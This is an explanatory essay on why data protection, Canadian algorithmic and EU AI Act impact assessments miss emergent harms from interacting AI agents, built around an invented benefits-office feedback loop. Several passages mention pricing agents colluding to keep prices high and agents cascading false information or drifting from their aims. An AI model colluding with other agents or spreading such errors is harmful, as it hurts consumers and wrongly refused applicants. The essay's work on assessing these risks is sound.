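# Why impact assessments struggle with emergent behaviour in interacting AI systems

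## What an impact assessment does and what counts as emergent behaviour

An impact assessment is a study that an organisation writes before it uses a system. It describes whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. The practice began with construction projects and has spread to software, and several governments now require it for some uses of AI. An assessor usually examines one system run by one organisation. But AI systems increasingly act on one another, and some harms arise only from these interactions, as when the pricing programs of rival shops keep each other's prices high. Someone who inspected either program alone might find nothing wrong. How much of this an assessor could foresee depends partly on what an assessment involves and partly on what people mean by "emergent", a word that writers on computing have used in conflicting ways.

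### The steps of an assessment

*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl and colleagues, 2023) examined 181 documents, found 38 that were impact assessments for AI, and reported some convergence but no full agreement on their content or structure. From these it derived a baseline process, which *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI* sets out in order. The owner of the assessment first describes the system's purpose, technical specification and benefits, then decides whether to expect social or ethical effects. If so, the next step is to identify the groups of people with a stake, then the issues that might affect them and the metrics for judging each issue. The organisation combines the results with its other assessments and plans how to reduce the harm. Assessors commonly also rate each possible harm by likelihood and severity, and review the document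 when the system changes.

The system description comes first, and the rest of the assessment depends on it. When writing it, the assessor sets a system boundary, which separates what the assessment will examine from what it will treat as surroundings. The list of stakeholders is unlikely to include people who will be harmed by something outside that boundary.

AI impact assessments are modelled on environmental ones. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 made federal agencies study the effects of major projects before approving them. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a comparison of five kinds of impact assessment by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes an example. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to build dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who recorded the condition of the air, soil and water and the presence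 of vulnerable species, graded the likely impacts by severity, and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no construction. The Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse the permit, opened the study to public comment and then judged it. The consultants could also draw on several decades of research into how land responds to gas development. AI assessors have little comparable research on how agents respond to one another. Often no outside body judges their work either. Companies mostly carry out data protection assessments themselves, for example, and publish them only if they choose to.

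The evidence available to an assessment also depends on when it is done. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) contrasts assessment before use, which rests on earlier cases, test measurements and design records, with assessment afterwards, which can draw on field observation and interviews. Those who favour later assessment argue that the effects people are worst at predicting are likely to be the most important ones to observe. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) advises organisations on when in a system's life to assess it. But data protection and environmental assessments normally take place before launch, when the only measurements of the new system come from tests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observed that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation.

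### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that impacts are constructs, measurable stand-ins for harm that organisations and their overseers agree on so that they can act. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much pollutant a river will carry with and without a project, but does not measure the illness and inedible crops that make pollution matter. In hiring software, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone is unfairly turned down for a job.

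The stand-ins are necessary because harms must be described before anyone can manage them. But a harm with no agreed stand-in has no place on the assessment form, so it tends to go unassessed. Metcalf and colleagues call one consequence the "assessor's regress": an organisation detects harms by conducting an assessment, then judges the assessment adequate because it detected the harms. This circular reasoning gives the assessor no way to identify what is missing, and the organisation ends up answerable only for the impacts that its own process could foresee. They propose an outside body with the power to demand changes, together with agreement among experts and affected people on what the assessment must cover.

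Their most striking case is the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants listed effects on rights such as security and privacy, but never used the word "refugee". This is good evidence about the vocabulary assessments use, but weaker evidence about assessors' foresight, because the consultants were writing after the event. The overall argument rests on history and comparison, without a count of the harms assessors have missed.

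The point still applies to interacting systems. The best-developed measures, such as false positive rates and disparities between demographic groups, describe one system at a time. Watkins and colleagues include harms from "multiple layers of individually-managed" decision systems among those that strain the usual practice, and they ask how anyone could attribute such an effect to one cause under one organisation's control. But if people construct the categories, they can also add to them, as Metcalf and colleagues stress. An agency could add a line about other agents to its form tomorrow, but filling it in takes facts and a method, which are harder to get.

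### Agents and emergence

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by observing and acting, for instance by using software tools. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the category has no sharp boundary, and they tend to reserve the word for more autonomous systems. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when each can affect what another does or knows, even if they have different owners.

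Similar-sounding definitions of emergent behaviour differ in how hard it must be to predict from a system's parts. *A Program of Work for Understanding Emergent Behavior in Global Grid Systems* (Dabrowski and Mills, 2006) defines it as system-wide properties that cannot be deduced directly from analysing the individual components. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, gives much the same definition and adds that the behaviour arises through the components' interaction. *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) requires only that the behaviour be hard to predict from the parts.

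Under Mogul's version, fewer behaviours count as emergent as analysts improve. Rushby (2013) raised this worry in *Emergent Misbehavior*, asking "Emergent or just unexpected?" He answered that such failures were probably just unexpected, though he thought it might still be useful to treat them as a separate kind in sufficiently complicated settings. The stricter version has the opposite problem, because it counts a behaviour as emergent only if nobody could deduce it from the parts. Nobody who studied only the parts could then foresee it, so most impact assessments would fail by definition, before anyone had examined a case.

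It is more useful to define emergent behaviour by tests, as behaviour of the whole that appears when the parts interact but not when someone tests each part alone. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the behaviour surprises anyone. A traffic jam is emergent even if a traffic engineer expects it at five o'clock, because no car forms a jam on its own. A program that astonishes its makers while running by itself is merely surprising. The definition also excludes a fault in one part, because a good enough test of that part would reveal it. Darius and colleagues borrow a classification from Fromm that makes a similar distinction. In that classification, plain faults belong to systems without feedback from the whole to its parts, while the cases that worry Darius and colleagues have such feedback.

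Hammond and colleagues illustrated the difference by training one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they yield to the left. When the two models had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that two models can fail together even when each follows a sensible rule. It was small, and its designers chose the conventions to clash, so it doesn't indicate how often such failures happen on roads.

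A little notation makes the reason exact. Let a<sub>i</sub> be the action of agent i and H the total harm. Sometimes harm splits into separate terms:

H(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub>) = h<sub>1</sub>(a<sub>1</sub>) + … + h<sub>n</sub>(a<sub>n</sub>)

Assessors can then study each agent alone and add up the results, although adding them up is itself difficult when many small harms affect the same river. In an idealised version of the two drivers' situation, each yields left (L) or right (R), and the harm is 0 if they choose the same side and 1 if they do not. So H(L, L) + H(R, R) = 0, while H(L, R) + H(R, L) = 2. If harm were a sum of separate terms, these totals would have to be equal, because each would contain h<sub>1</sub>(L), h<sub>1</sub>(R), h<sub>2</sub>(L) and h<sub>2</sub>(R) exactly once. They are not equal, so no pair of individual scores can add up to the correct harm for every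 combination of choices.

The harm is still foreseeable, because anyone who thinks of putting the two drivers together can fill in a table with four cells. But the table grows quickly. Ten agents with five possible actions each need 50 tests if tested separately, but their actions can combine in 9,765,625 ways. Agents that learn also change their actions in response to one another, so how an agent behaves when tested alone may be a poor guide to how it will behave with others.

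Joint behaviour includes collusion, feedback loops and cascading failures. Competitors collude when they keep prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input, directly or through other systems. In a cascading failure, the failure of one part causes others to fail. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascades. This is right about the whole pattern but slightly too strong about the individual behaviours that contribute to it, since a test of one agent can show, for example, that it reacts sharply to a certain kind of input.

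### The benefits office

In an invented case, a public benefits office uses an eligibility agent to decide applications. Another agency runs a fraud-detection agent and sends the agent's warnings to the office. Applicants write their applications with the help of personal agents from various companies.

The personal agents learn from results, so they drift towards wording that gets applications approved. After some months, thousands of truthful applications read almost alike. The fraud agent flags them because it was trained on older files, in which near-identical text usually meant an organised group was making false claims. The eligibility agent treats a flag as evidence and refuses some people who qualify. Those refusals go back to the fraud agency as examples of fraud, so after the next round of training the fraud agent gives similar wording even more weight. Meanwhile, the personal agents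 have fewer approvals to learn from and converge on whatever phrasing still works.

Each agent could have passed its own test on last year's applications. The harm is also joint, as the notation defines it, because whether an applicant's polished sentence leads to a refusal depends on how many other people's agents have written the same sentence.

This is partly an ordinary fault, since nobody should train a fraud detector on refusals as if they were proven fraud. But the practice did little damage while flags were rare, and the behaviour of personal agents that neither agency runs made them common. Many real cases will probably be mixed in this way, with a weakness in one part that stays harmless until the other parts change their behaviour.

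Darius and colleagues worked out a longer, similar scenario with agents acting for authorities and for citizens. It starts with discrimination, when an authority's agent rates someone as high risk using proxies for ethnicity or poverty, such as neighbourhood. Other agencies receive the label without the reasoning behind it. Their agents rely on similar data and reach similar ratings, which look like independent confirmation. Citizens' agents adapt their requests, but requests that seem over-optimised also arouse suspicion. Closer scrutiny of the people labelled then uncovers more infractions, which appears to justify the label. The invented case can start from convergence alone, without discrimination, but the feedback loop works the same way.

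The scenario's early steps draw on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods and could pass its risk ratings to other agencies. The later steps, which extend to the erosion of democracy, are conjecture. Darius and colleagues call the analysis prospective and say that, to their knowledge, no welfare system yet used multi-agent systems of this kind. The general direction is less speculative, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes organisations that already have agents in production and a trend towards agents that work together across organisational boundaries.

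### Four questions

Suppose the benefits office assessed its eligibility agent and missed all this. Knowing only that the assessment failed would not help much, because it could have failed in several places, and each would need a different fix.

| Question | What it means | What would repair a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Was the interaction inside the system boundary? | A wider boundary |
| Knowledge | Could the assessor learn the facts? | Disclosure by the other organisations |
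| Prediction | Would an available method have shown the behaviour? | Better methods, or close observation after launch |
| Authority | Could the assessor's organisation have changed the outcome? | A joint decision, or a regulator with power over all the parties |

The office may have described its own agent and treated the fraud flags as input data, which is a failure of scope and the easiest to fix. Or it may have asked about the flags, but the other agency would not reveal how it trains its detector. Data & Society calls this problem "limited access" and notes that assessors without the facts fall back on estimates and hypothetical models. Even with the facts, the office would need a way to run the three kinds of agent together and to guess how personal agents that do not yet exist will write.

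An organisation can lack authority even when the other answers are all yes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an organisation that runs every agent in its own claims process can change any of them. The benefits office can tell its eligibility agent to ignore the flags, which would break the loop but let some real fraud through. It cannot retrain the other agency's detector or control what the applicants' agents write.

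## The European data protection assessment

If the benefits office is in the European Union, the law requires it to assess its eligibility agent. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, and processing covers almost anything an organisation does with it, from collection to deletion. Regulators have recently published a detailed form for the DPIA and two documents on AI agents, which make it possible to check fairly precisely how much of the office's feedback loop a conscientious assessor would have recorded.

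### What Article 35 requires

Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, traces the requirement to a change in how data processing is regulated. Organisations once had to notify regulators of most processing in advance. Since 2018 they have had to assess it themselves and be able to justify the result. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

A DPIA is compulsory for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a benefit. It is also compulsory for large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, and for large-scale monitoring of public places. For other cases, European regulators have published nine warning signs, including scoring people, combining datasets and using new technology. A system that shows two of them usually needs a DPIA, and the eligibility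 agent shows at least six. But all nine describe the controller's own processing, so a system that is low-risk alone but harmful in combination with others may never trigger an assessment.

In the assessment, the controller must systematically describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals, and set out the measures planned against those risks. Article 35 also allows one assessment to cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks, so ten offices installing the same eligibility agent could share one. The controller must review the assessment at least when the risk changes.

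If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the controller must consult its national data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases. An organisation that skips a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office may also have to carry out a separate fundamental rights impact assessment under the EU AI Act.

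### The template

The law prescribes no format for the assessment. On 10 March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted a common one. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), using it is optional, but all the authorities are to start adopting it after a public consultation, either as their only form or as a model for national ones. The consultation ran until 9 June, and version 1.0 still appears to be current in December 2026.

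The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has seven parts, which the benefits office might fill in like this:

| Part | What the controller enters | The office's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Overview | Controllers, processors, launch date, reasons for the DPIA, what it includes and leaves out | The office is the controller, and the company hosting the agent is its processor. The DPIA covers decisions on benefit applications |
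| 1. Description | Personal data, purposes, other uses, context, data flows, supporting systems | Applications and fraud flags come in. Decisions go to applicants, and refusals go to the fraud agency |
| 2. Analysis | Legal basis, recipients, retention periods, data quality, existing safeguards | A public task under benefits law, with a maximum error rate for flags |
| 3. Necessity and proportionality | Risks when everything works as designed, and whether a less intrusive method would do | Wrongful refusals, and a comparison with human caseworkers |
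| 4. Risk | Risks from accidents, errors and attacks, scores for all risks, further measures | Data leaks and mismatched files, with stricter access controls |
| 5. Interested parties | Advice of the data protection officer, views of the people affected | Comments from a claimants' group |
| 6. Decision | Reject, consult the authority, approve, or approve with conditions | Approve, on condition that applicants can appeal to a caseworker |

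Several fields concern other organisations. Field 0.1 has a separate table for each joint controller, and field 0.2 covers processors, which handle data on the controller's behalf, and their subcontractors. In field 1.2, the controller describes the data flows stage by stage, ideally with a diagram. Field 1.3 covers supporting systems. Examples in the companion guide, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), include AI models and the interfaces through which a controller shares data with third parties. Field 2.2 lists the recipients of each item of data.

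Field 0.5 matters most for interactions between AI systems, because there the EDPB wants controllers to state what they have left out of the assessment and why. The EDPB is directly asking them where they have drawn the system boundary, but assessors can only list omissions they have thought of.

### What the office would record and what it would miss

The office would record much of its loop, because field 1.2 covers both the flags it collects from the fraud agency and the refusals it sends back. A diagram of these flows would show a circle. Field 1.1 also covers any reuse of the data for another purpose, and training a fraud detector is a different purpose from deciding on benefits. An attentive assessor would therefore call the fraud agency to ask what it does with the refusals, but a less attentive one would just write "fraud prevention" and go on to the next field.

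The applicants' agents have no obvious place in the assessment. Field 1.2 would record that applicants submit their applications online, which is true whether a person or a program wrote them. An applicant's writing assistant is neither a controller or processor of the office's data nor one of the office's supporting systems. It is most likely to come up in part 5, if a claimants' group mentions that half its members use the same assistant. The EDPB asks for such groups' views only "where appropriate", though a controller that doesn't consult anyone must explain why.

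The template has two fields for identifying risks. Field 4.1 covers risks whose root cause is a deviation from the plan, such as a software bug or an attack. Field 3.1 covers risks that exist even if everything works as designed and all the actors follow the rules, which nearly describes emergent harm. Most of the loop belongs in field 3.1, but the EDPB's examples of risk sources for that field are features of the controller's own processing, such as unique identifiers and long retention periods, so little on the form would prompt an assessor to think of the loop.

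Suppose the assessor does think of it. The standard method, as the EDPB describes it, multiplies likelihood by severity. For a truthful applicant, the likelihood of a refusal caused by a flag is:

P(flag and refusal) = P(flag) × P(refusal, given a flag)

The office controls only the second factor. Suppose the fraud agent flags 1 in 1,000 truthful applications at launch, and the eligibility agent refuses half of the people flagged. The likelihood is then 1 in 2,000, which an assessor might well call low. If the personal agents' wording converges and the share flagged rises to 1 in 10, the likelihood becomes 1 in 20, a hundred times higher, even though the eligibility agent has not changed.

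Any figure the office enters is therefore correct only as long as the number and behaviour of other people's agents stay the same. The office could record the number of applicants using similar assistants in the template's column for "modulating factors", which raise or lower a risk, but it would still have to guess how that number will grow.

### How legal roles draw the boundary

The EDPB wants controllers to describe the full chain of "controller, processors and sub-processors". Anyone outside that chain appears only as a source or recipient of data, if at all. So the legal roles largely determine the system boundary, and they determine whom the office can question.

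The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) has published guidance for organisations that use agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which offers a practical way to work out these roles. The organisation should imagine that a member of staff or an outside firm did the agent's job, and ask what role each party would have. For example, an outside company that supplies an agent to book staff travel is a processor, just as a travel agency hired to do so would be. A service that receives no personal data and cannot link a request to anyone has no role. When a clinic's agent sends treatment data to a patient's insurer, both the clinic and the insurer are controllers.

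By this reasoning, the company that hosts the eligibility agent is a processor. It has a contract with the office and must help with the DPIA. The fraud agency decides for itself why and how it looks for fraud, so it is a separate controller, and the office has no general right to inspect its detector. The office and the agency would be joint controllers if they jointly decided why and how to process the data, for instance by commissioning a shared screening system. They would then have to set out who was responsible for what.

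The companies that supply the applicants' agents work for the applicants, so the office can see the text that arrives but cannot make those companies disclose how an agent learns or how many other applicants use it. Applicants generally have no duties under the GDPR when they use an agent for purely personal affairs. The AEPD excludes domestic use from its guidance but notes that it may also raise legal issues.

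The AEPD's exercise is a good way to assign responsibility, but it can hide joint behaviour. If thousands of human helpers replaced the applicants' agents, much of the convergence would probably disappear, because helpers who had never met would not all revise their wording in response to the same results. The loop would not occur with human helpers, even though the legal roles would be the same.

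Even organisations that have contracts with each other can lack facts they need. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that nobody in an AI supply chain has a complete picture. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and those customers may not know how it fails. Suppliers may keep a risk confidential or be unaware that they created it. Some risks arise when several suppliers' components interact, and appear only in use. The benefits office has all these problems with its own suppliers, and the applicants' agents are outside its supply chain.

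Article 35 also applies only to the processing of personal data, however serious the harm a system could cause without it. For example, if two shops' pricing programs react only to each other's prices, they could keep those prices high without either shop having to write a DPIA.

### The Spanish and UK regulators on agents

The AEPD warns against simply adding up the weaknesses of a system's components because, as with the two drivers, their interaction can create new weaknesses or multiply old ones. It uses "emergent" in the strict sense, for what nobody could deduce from the parts. It also describes feedback loops in which several agents spread an error, such as a biased decision, over thousands of runs before anyone detects it.

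The AEPD notes that an agent may act differently when it receives the same input twice, because one different word from the language model or a short delay in an outside service can change the whole plan. It concludes that this makes checks before use less reliable. These checks include audits and regression tests, which rerun old cases after a change. The AEPD recommends recording the inputs and random settings behind each decision so that staff can replay it, and testing the system against reference cases with known correct results. It also suggests automatic cut-offs for agents caught in a loop, and a gradual introduction that starts with low-risk tasks.

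The AEPD attributes unrepeatable behaviour to poor control of particular systems and denies that it is inherent in agents. This is plausible when one organisation runs everything. The AEPD describes a multi-agent system as one in which each agent has strictly defined responsibilities and a software layer always coordinates them. But nobody coordinates the eligibility agent with the fraud agent and the applicants' assistants. The office could replay every refusal perfectly and find that each followed correctly from the application and its flag.

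The AEPD says that whether using agents makes a DPIA compulsory depends on the processing and the type of agent. It says an organisation that adds agents to processing it has already assessed should review the assessment.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closer to addressing the benefits office's situation. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with much the same DPIA duty. In January 2026 the ICO published a report on AI agents. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* distinguishes interaction across several systems from interaction within one. The ICO expects interaction across systems to worsen problems of accountability, accuracy and security, and accepts that these problems may persist even when organisations have taken the best steps they can.

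The chapter also describes "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent passes plausible but false information to others, and "drift", in which an agent's decisions move away from their original aims as it responds to its surroundings. It mentions that agents might collude, but leaves effects on competition out of scope. It does not discuss feedback loops as such.

The ICO keeps its usual rule that an organisation expecting a high risk must carry out a DPIA, and must work out how to meet its obligations before processing starts. It accepts that careful work by each organisation may not be enough, but still asks each one to do its own separate assessment. Both regulators mostly describe what could happen and offer little evidence on how often it does.

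### Joint assessment and review

A defender of the DPIA could reply that the law already lets the office and the fraud agency assess their systems together, and that the duty to review covers any later changes.

The rule on single assessments is a poor fit for the first part of this reply, because it groups similar operations, whereas the loop connects quite different ones. The GDPR's preamble is more flexible and supports broader assessments when several controllers plan a common application or processing environment. The two agencies could also cooperate voluntarily in any case.

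A joint assessment would be useful because staff from the two agencies would probably notice that the fraud agency was training its detector on refusals that its own flags had caused. The agency could then train only on cases that investigators had confirmed as fraud, and the detector would stop reinforcing itself. But it would still flag similar wording because of what it had learned from older files, and the staff still wouldn't know what the applicants' agents were about to do.

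Someone who read two separate DPIAs side by side could still see the part of the loop that runs between the agencies, because the documents would show refusals leaving the office and entering the fraud agency's training data. The template has a field for whether the controller will publish or share the document, but the EDPB advises against publishing sensitive information, and a fraud agency could easily argue that how its detector works is sensitive.

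The duty to review helps more with the applicants' agents. The EDPB's template lists a change in the "organisational or societal context" among the reasons to conduct a DPIA on existing processing. The spread of similar wording would qualify, even though the office's own system had not changed. The office could commit in the monitoring plan (field 4.2) to reopening the assessment if the share of flagged applications doubled. It would then probably get a warning long before the hundredfold rise calculated above.

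However, the office could easily misread the warning, because a rise in flags looks like a rise in fraud and the refusals that follow seem to confirm it. To tell the difference, the office could give a random sample of flagged applications to caseworkers who cannot see the flags. If they approved most of the sample, the flags would be the problem. This check is cheap and would probably work, and the office would not need to have foreseen the loop, only to have suspected that the meaning of a flag might change. But nothing in the template prompts the check, and some people would lose their benefits before it produced a result.

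### The four questions

The assessment's scope covers only part of the interaction. The exchange of flags and refusals belongs on the form, but the fraud agency's training process appears only if the office asks about it, and the applicants' agents are out of scope. The EDPB could easily improve this by adding a line to field 1.2 for listing the automated systems, whoever owns them, that are likely to react to the controller's decisions.

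The office has a right to information from its processor and can persuade the fraud agency to share information. It cannot get information from the applicants' suppliers, and a better form would not change that. It could still learn something by asking applicants which assistants they use, or by measuring how similar their applications are.

**Prediction.** The EDPB lets controllers use any method, but the template includes no method for assessing interaction. The AEPD's reference cases would not have helped much, because the obvious cases to use are last year's applications, which were written before the assistants adapted. The AEPD also lists simulation as an evaluation method, and a simulation might have shown the loop if it had included applicants' agents that learned from results.

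The office still cannot retrain the fraud agency's detector. But the national data protection authority has power over both organisations, and the office could alert it to the loop by consulting it before launch. The office normally has to do this only if it rates its own remaining risk as high, and controllers can underrate their risks. Rijo notes that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35.

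A benefits office may have to consult the authority regardless of its score, because the GDPR lets national law require consultation or prior authorisation for processing connected with social protection. The authority also has some power over the companies behind the personal agents, but helping people word truthful applications does not break any data protection rule.

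## Canada's algorithmic assessment and the EU AI Act

Canadian federal departments assess automated decisions with a scored questionnaire. The EU's AI Act puts most of its assessment duties on the companies that build AI systems and requires a shorter study from some of the organisations that use them. Unlike the DPIA, neither is limited to personal data, and both mention connections with other systems, so they might catch parts of the benefits office's loop that the DPIA misses.

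### How the Canadian questionnaire works

The algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is compulsory under a directive from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, even if an officer makes the final one. A department completes the AIA, a questionnaire, when it starts designing a system and again before using it, when it must publish the results.

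The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has, as of May 2026, 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage risk. Points for risk add up to a raw impact score, R, of at most 169. Points for mitigation add up to a separate score, M, of at most 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 61.6, gets 15% off its raw score. Its current score, S, is therefore:

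S = R, if M < 61.6

S = 0.85 × R, if M ≥ 61.6

A department with 61 mitigation points gets no discount, one with 62 gets all of it, and further measures earn nothing more. On an older version of the form, Public Services and Procurement Canada cut a raw score of 54 to 46 in this way. The current score, as a share of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Share of maximum | Points | Main consequences |
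|---|---|---|---|
| I. Little or no impact | 0–25% | Up to about 42 | Publish an explanation of common results |
| II. Moderate | 26–50% | Up to about 84 | Peer review by at least one qualified expert |
| III. High | 51–75% | Up to about 127 | Peer review, and more human involvement in decisions |
| IV. Very high | 76–100% | Up to 169 | The strictest requirements |

At Level I, the system may decide without direct human involvement. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that peer review is compulsory from Level II upwards. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, monitor outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. A system's level changes only if the department completes a new Algorithmic Impact Assessment, so meeting the level's requirements does not lower it.

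Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how one department filled in an earlier version of the form for a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. About 300,000 of these recalculations arise each year. The model predicts whether a claimant's rate will rise, fall or stay the same, so that the department can close the cases where nothing would change. It identifies those cases with 90% accuracy, and the worst error is to close the case of someone who was owed more. The model's raw score was 30, which meant Level I.

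Eight of those 30 points came from answering that the model used data from several sources and that it connected to other IT systems. But the department also took a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system, with no connections to any other system. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier answer about connections, yet the scoring allowed both. The department also pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog under the questions on how long the effects would last, on rights and on equality. One assessment cannot show how departments usually behave, but this one shows that a department can complete the form without thinking much about connections.

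### Scoring the eligibility agent

Suppose the benefits office and the fraud agency are both Canadian federal bodies, and the office completes an AIA before any applicant has a personal agent. The maximum score for each area below comes from the actual AIA, but the office's scores are illustrative.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Office's score | Question closest to the applicants' agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
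| Project | 10 | 22 | 11 | Might fraudsters target the system? |
| System | 9 | 17 | 6 | None |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 | Will the office's own algorithm keep learning? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 | None |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 34 | How serious is a wrongful refusal? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 37 | Will the system connect to other IT systems? |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **98** | |

The total is 58% of the maximum, so the eligibility agent is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 83.3, or 49%, and the agent would drop to Level II.

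Suppose thousands of applicants now start using personal agents, and the office fills in the form again. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. The office already answered yes to whether fraudsters might target the system, because any benefits system attracts them. The system already connects to the fraud agency's system and analyses free text, and its own algorithm still doesn't learn. No answer has changed, so the score stays at 98, and it would stay the same however the points were assigned.

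An unusually careful assessor might change one answer, to question 9.2, on whether the training and testing data are "representative of the clients being served". The assessor could reasonably answer no, because last year's applications no longer resemble this year's. But the clients are the same people, so the literal answer is still yes.

The office's impact ratings also don't depend on how many truthful applicants it refuses. The office rates how serious a wrongful refusal could be, how long its effects could last and whether the office can reverse them. The hundredfold increase that would raise the likelihood rating in a DPIA has no effect on the AIA score, though the office could mention it in an explanation box.

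The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is understandable for a first draft, before the design is settled, but the instruction also applies to the version the department publishes. A department that never finds out what its agent connects to can therefore score lower than one that does. The opposite rule would be safer for interacting systems, since ignorance about another organisation's system is itself a reason for concern.

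Departments must update the AIA on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes, but the applicants' agents change neither. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews where the system's environment is changing quickly, which fits this case. However, a review that repeats the same questions will probably produce the same score.

Peer review gives the AIA a better chance of finding the loop. The office has to commission one because the agent is at Level II or III, and an expert who read the project description might well ask what happens to refusals after they reach the fraud agency. A system that looked harmless on its own could be rated Level I and need no review, however dangerous it was in combination with others. The duty to publish also helps. The fraud agency's detector supports decisions about benefits, so it probably needs its own AIA, and an outsider could read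 the two together. But the standard question on data sharing has options such as "another federal department", with no requirement to name the department or describe what it does with the data.

### The fundamental rights assessment

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use them. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The eligibility agent is therefore high-risk. The benefits office is its deployer, and would also be its provider if it had built the agent.

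Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. They include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply, are exempt. The deployer must describe:

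1. the processes in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the kinds of people and groups likely to feel the effects
4. the specific risks of harm to them, in light of what the provider has disclosed
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The fraud flags would come up under the first item, since they are part of how the office decides, but nothing on the list prompts the office to think about other organisations' AI systems. The fourth item directs the office to the eligibility agent's provider for information, and the fraud agency is not that provider. So the FRIA gives the office no more access than the DPIA did to the facts that matter most for the loop. Article 27 treats the two assessments as complementary, and a deployer can use its DPIA to meet any FRIA requirements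 it already covers.

The FRIA has an advantage over the Canadian form once the system is running. The deployer must update it if any of the listed elements changes or goes out of date, and a hundredfold rise in wrongful refusals would make the fourth element badly out of date. The deployer must also send the assessment's results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the fraud detector is also high-risk, the same regulator might hold both agencies' assessments, but it would have to decide to compare them.

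Article 27 requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire for deployers. Adding a line about outside systems would improve the DPIA template, and the same line would fit in this questionnaire under the fourth item.

The duty does not apply yet. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems as part of a package of amendments called the AI omnibus. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page from the European Commission's help desk, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 27 is in the same chapter as the postponed requirements, so the benefits office should have until December 2027 to comply.

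### Where the Act mentions interaction

Providers have broader duties than deployers, and several of them directly concern interaction. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems.

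The eligibility agent's provider would have to study only part of the loop, because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. In terms of the four questions, the scope of the assessment depends on the provider's authority. The provider could limit how much weight its agent gives to a flag, or warn customers that a flag's meaning may change, so it would have to assess the risks that these measures could reduce. It has no influence over how the fraud agency trains its detector, and need not assess a risk that only the fraud agency could reduce.

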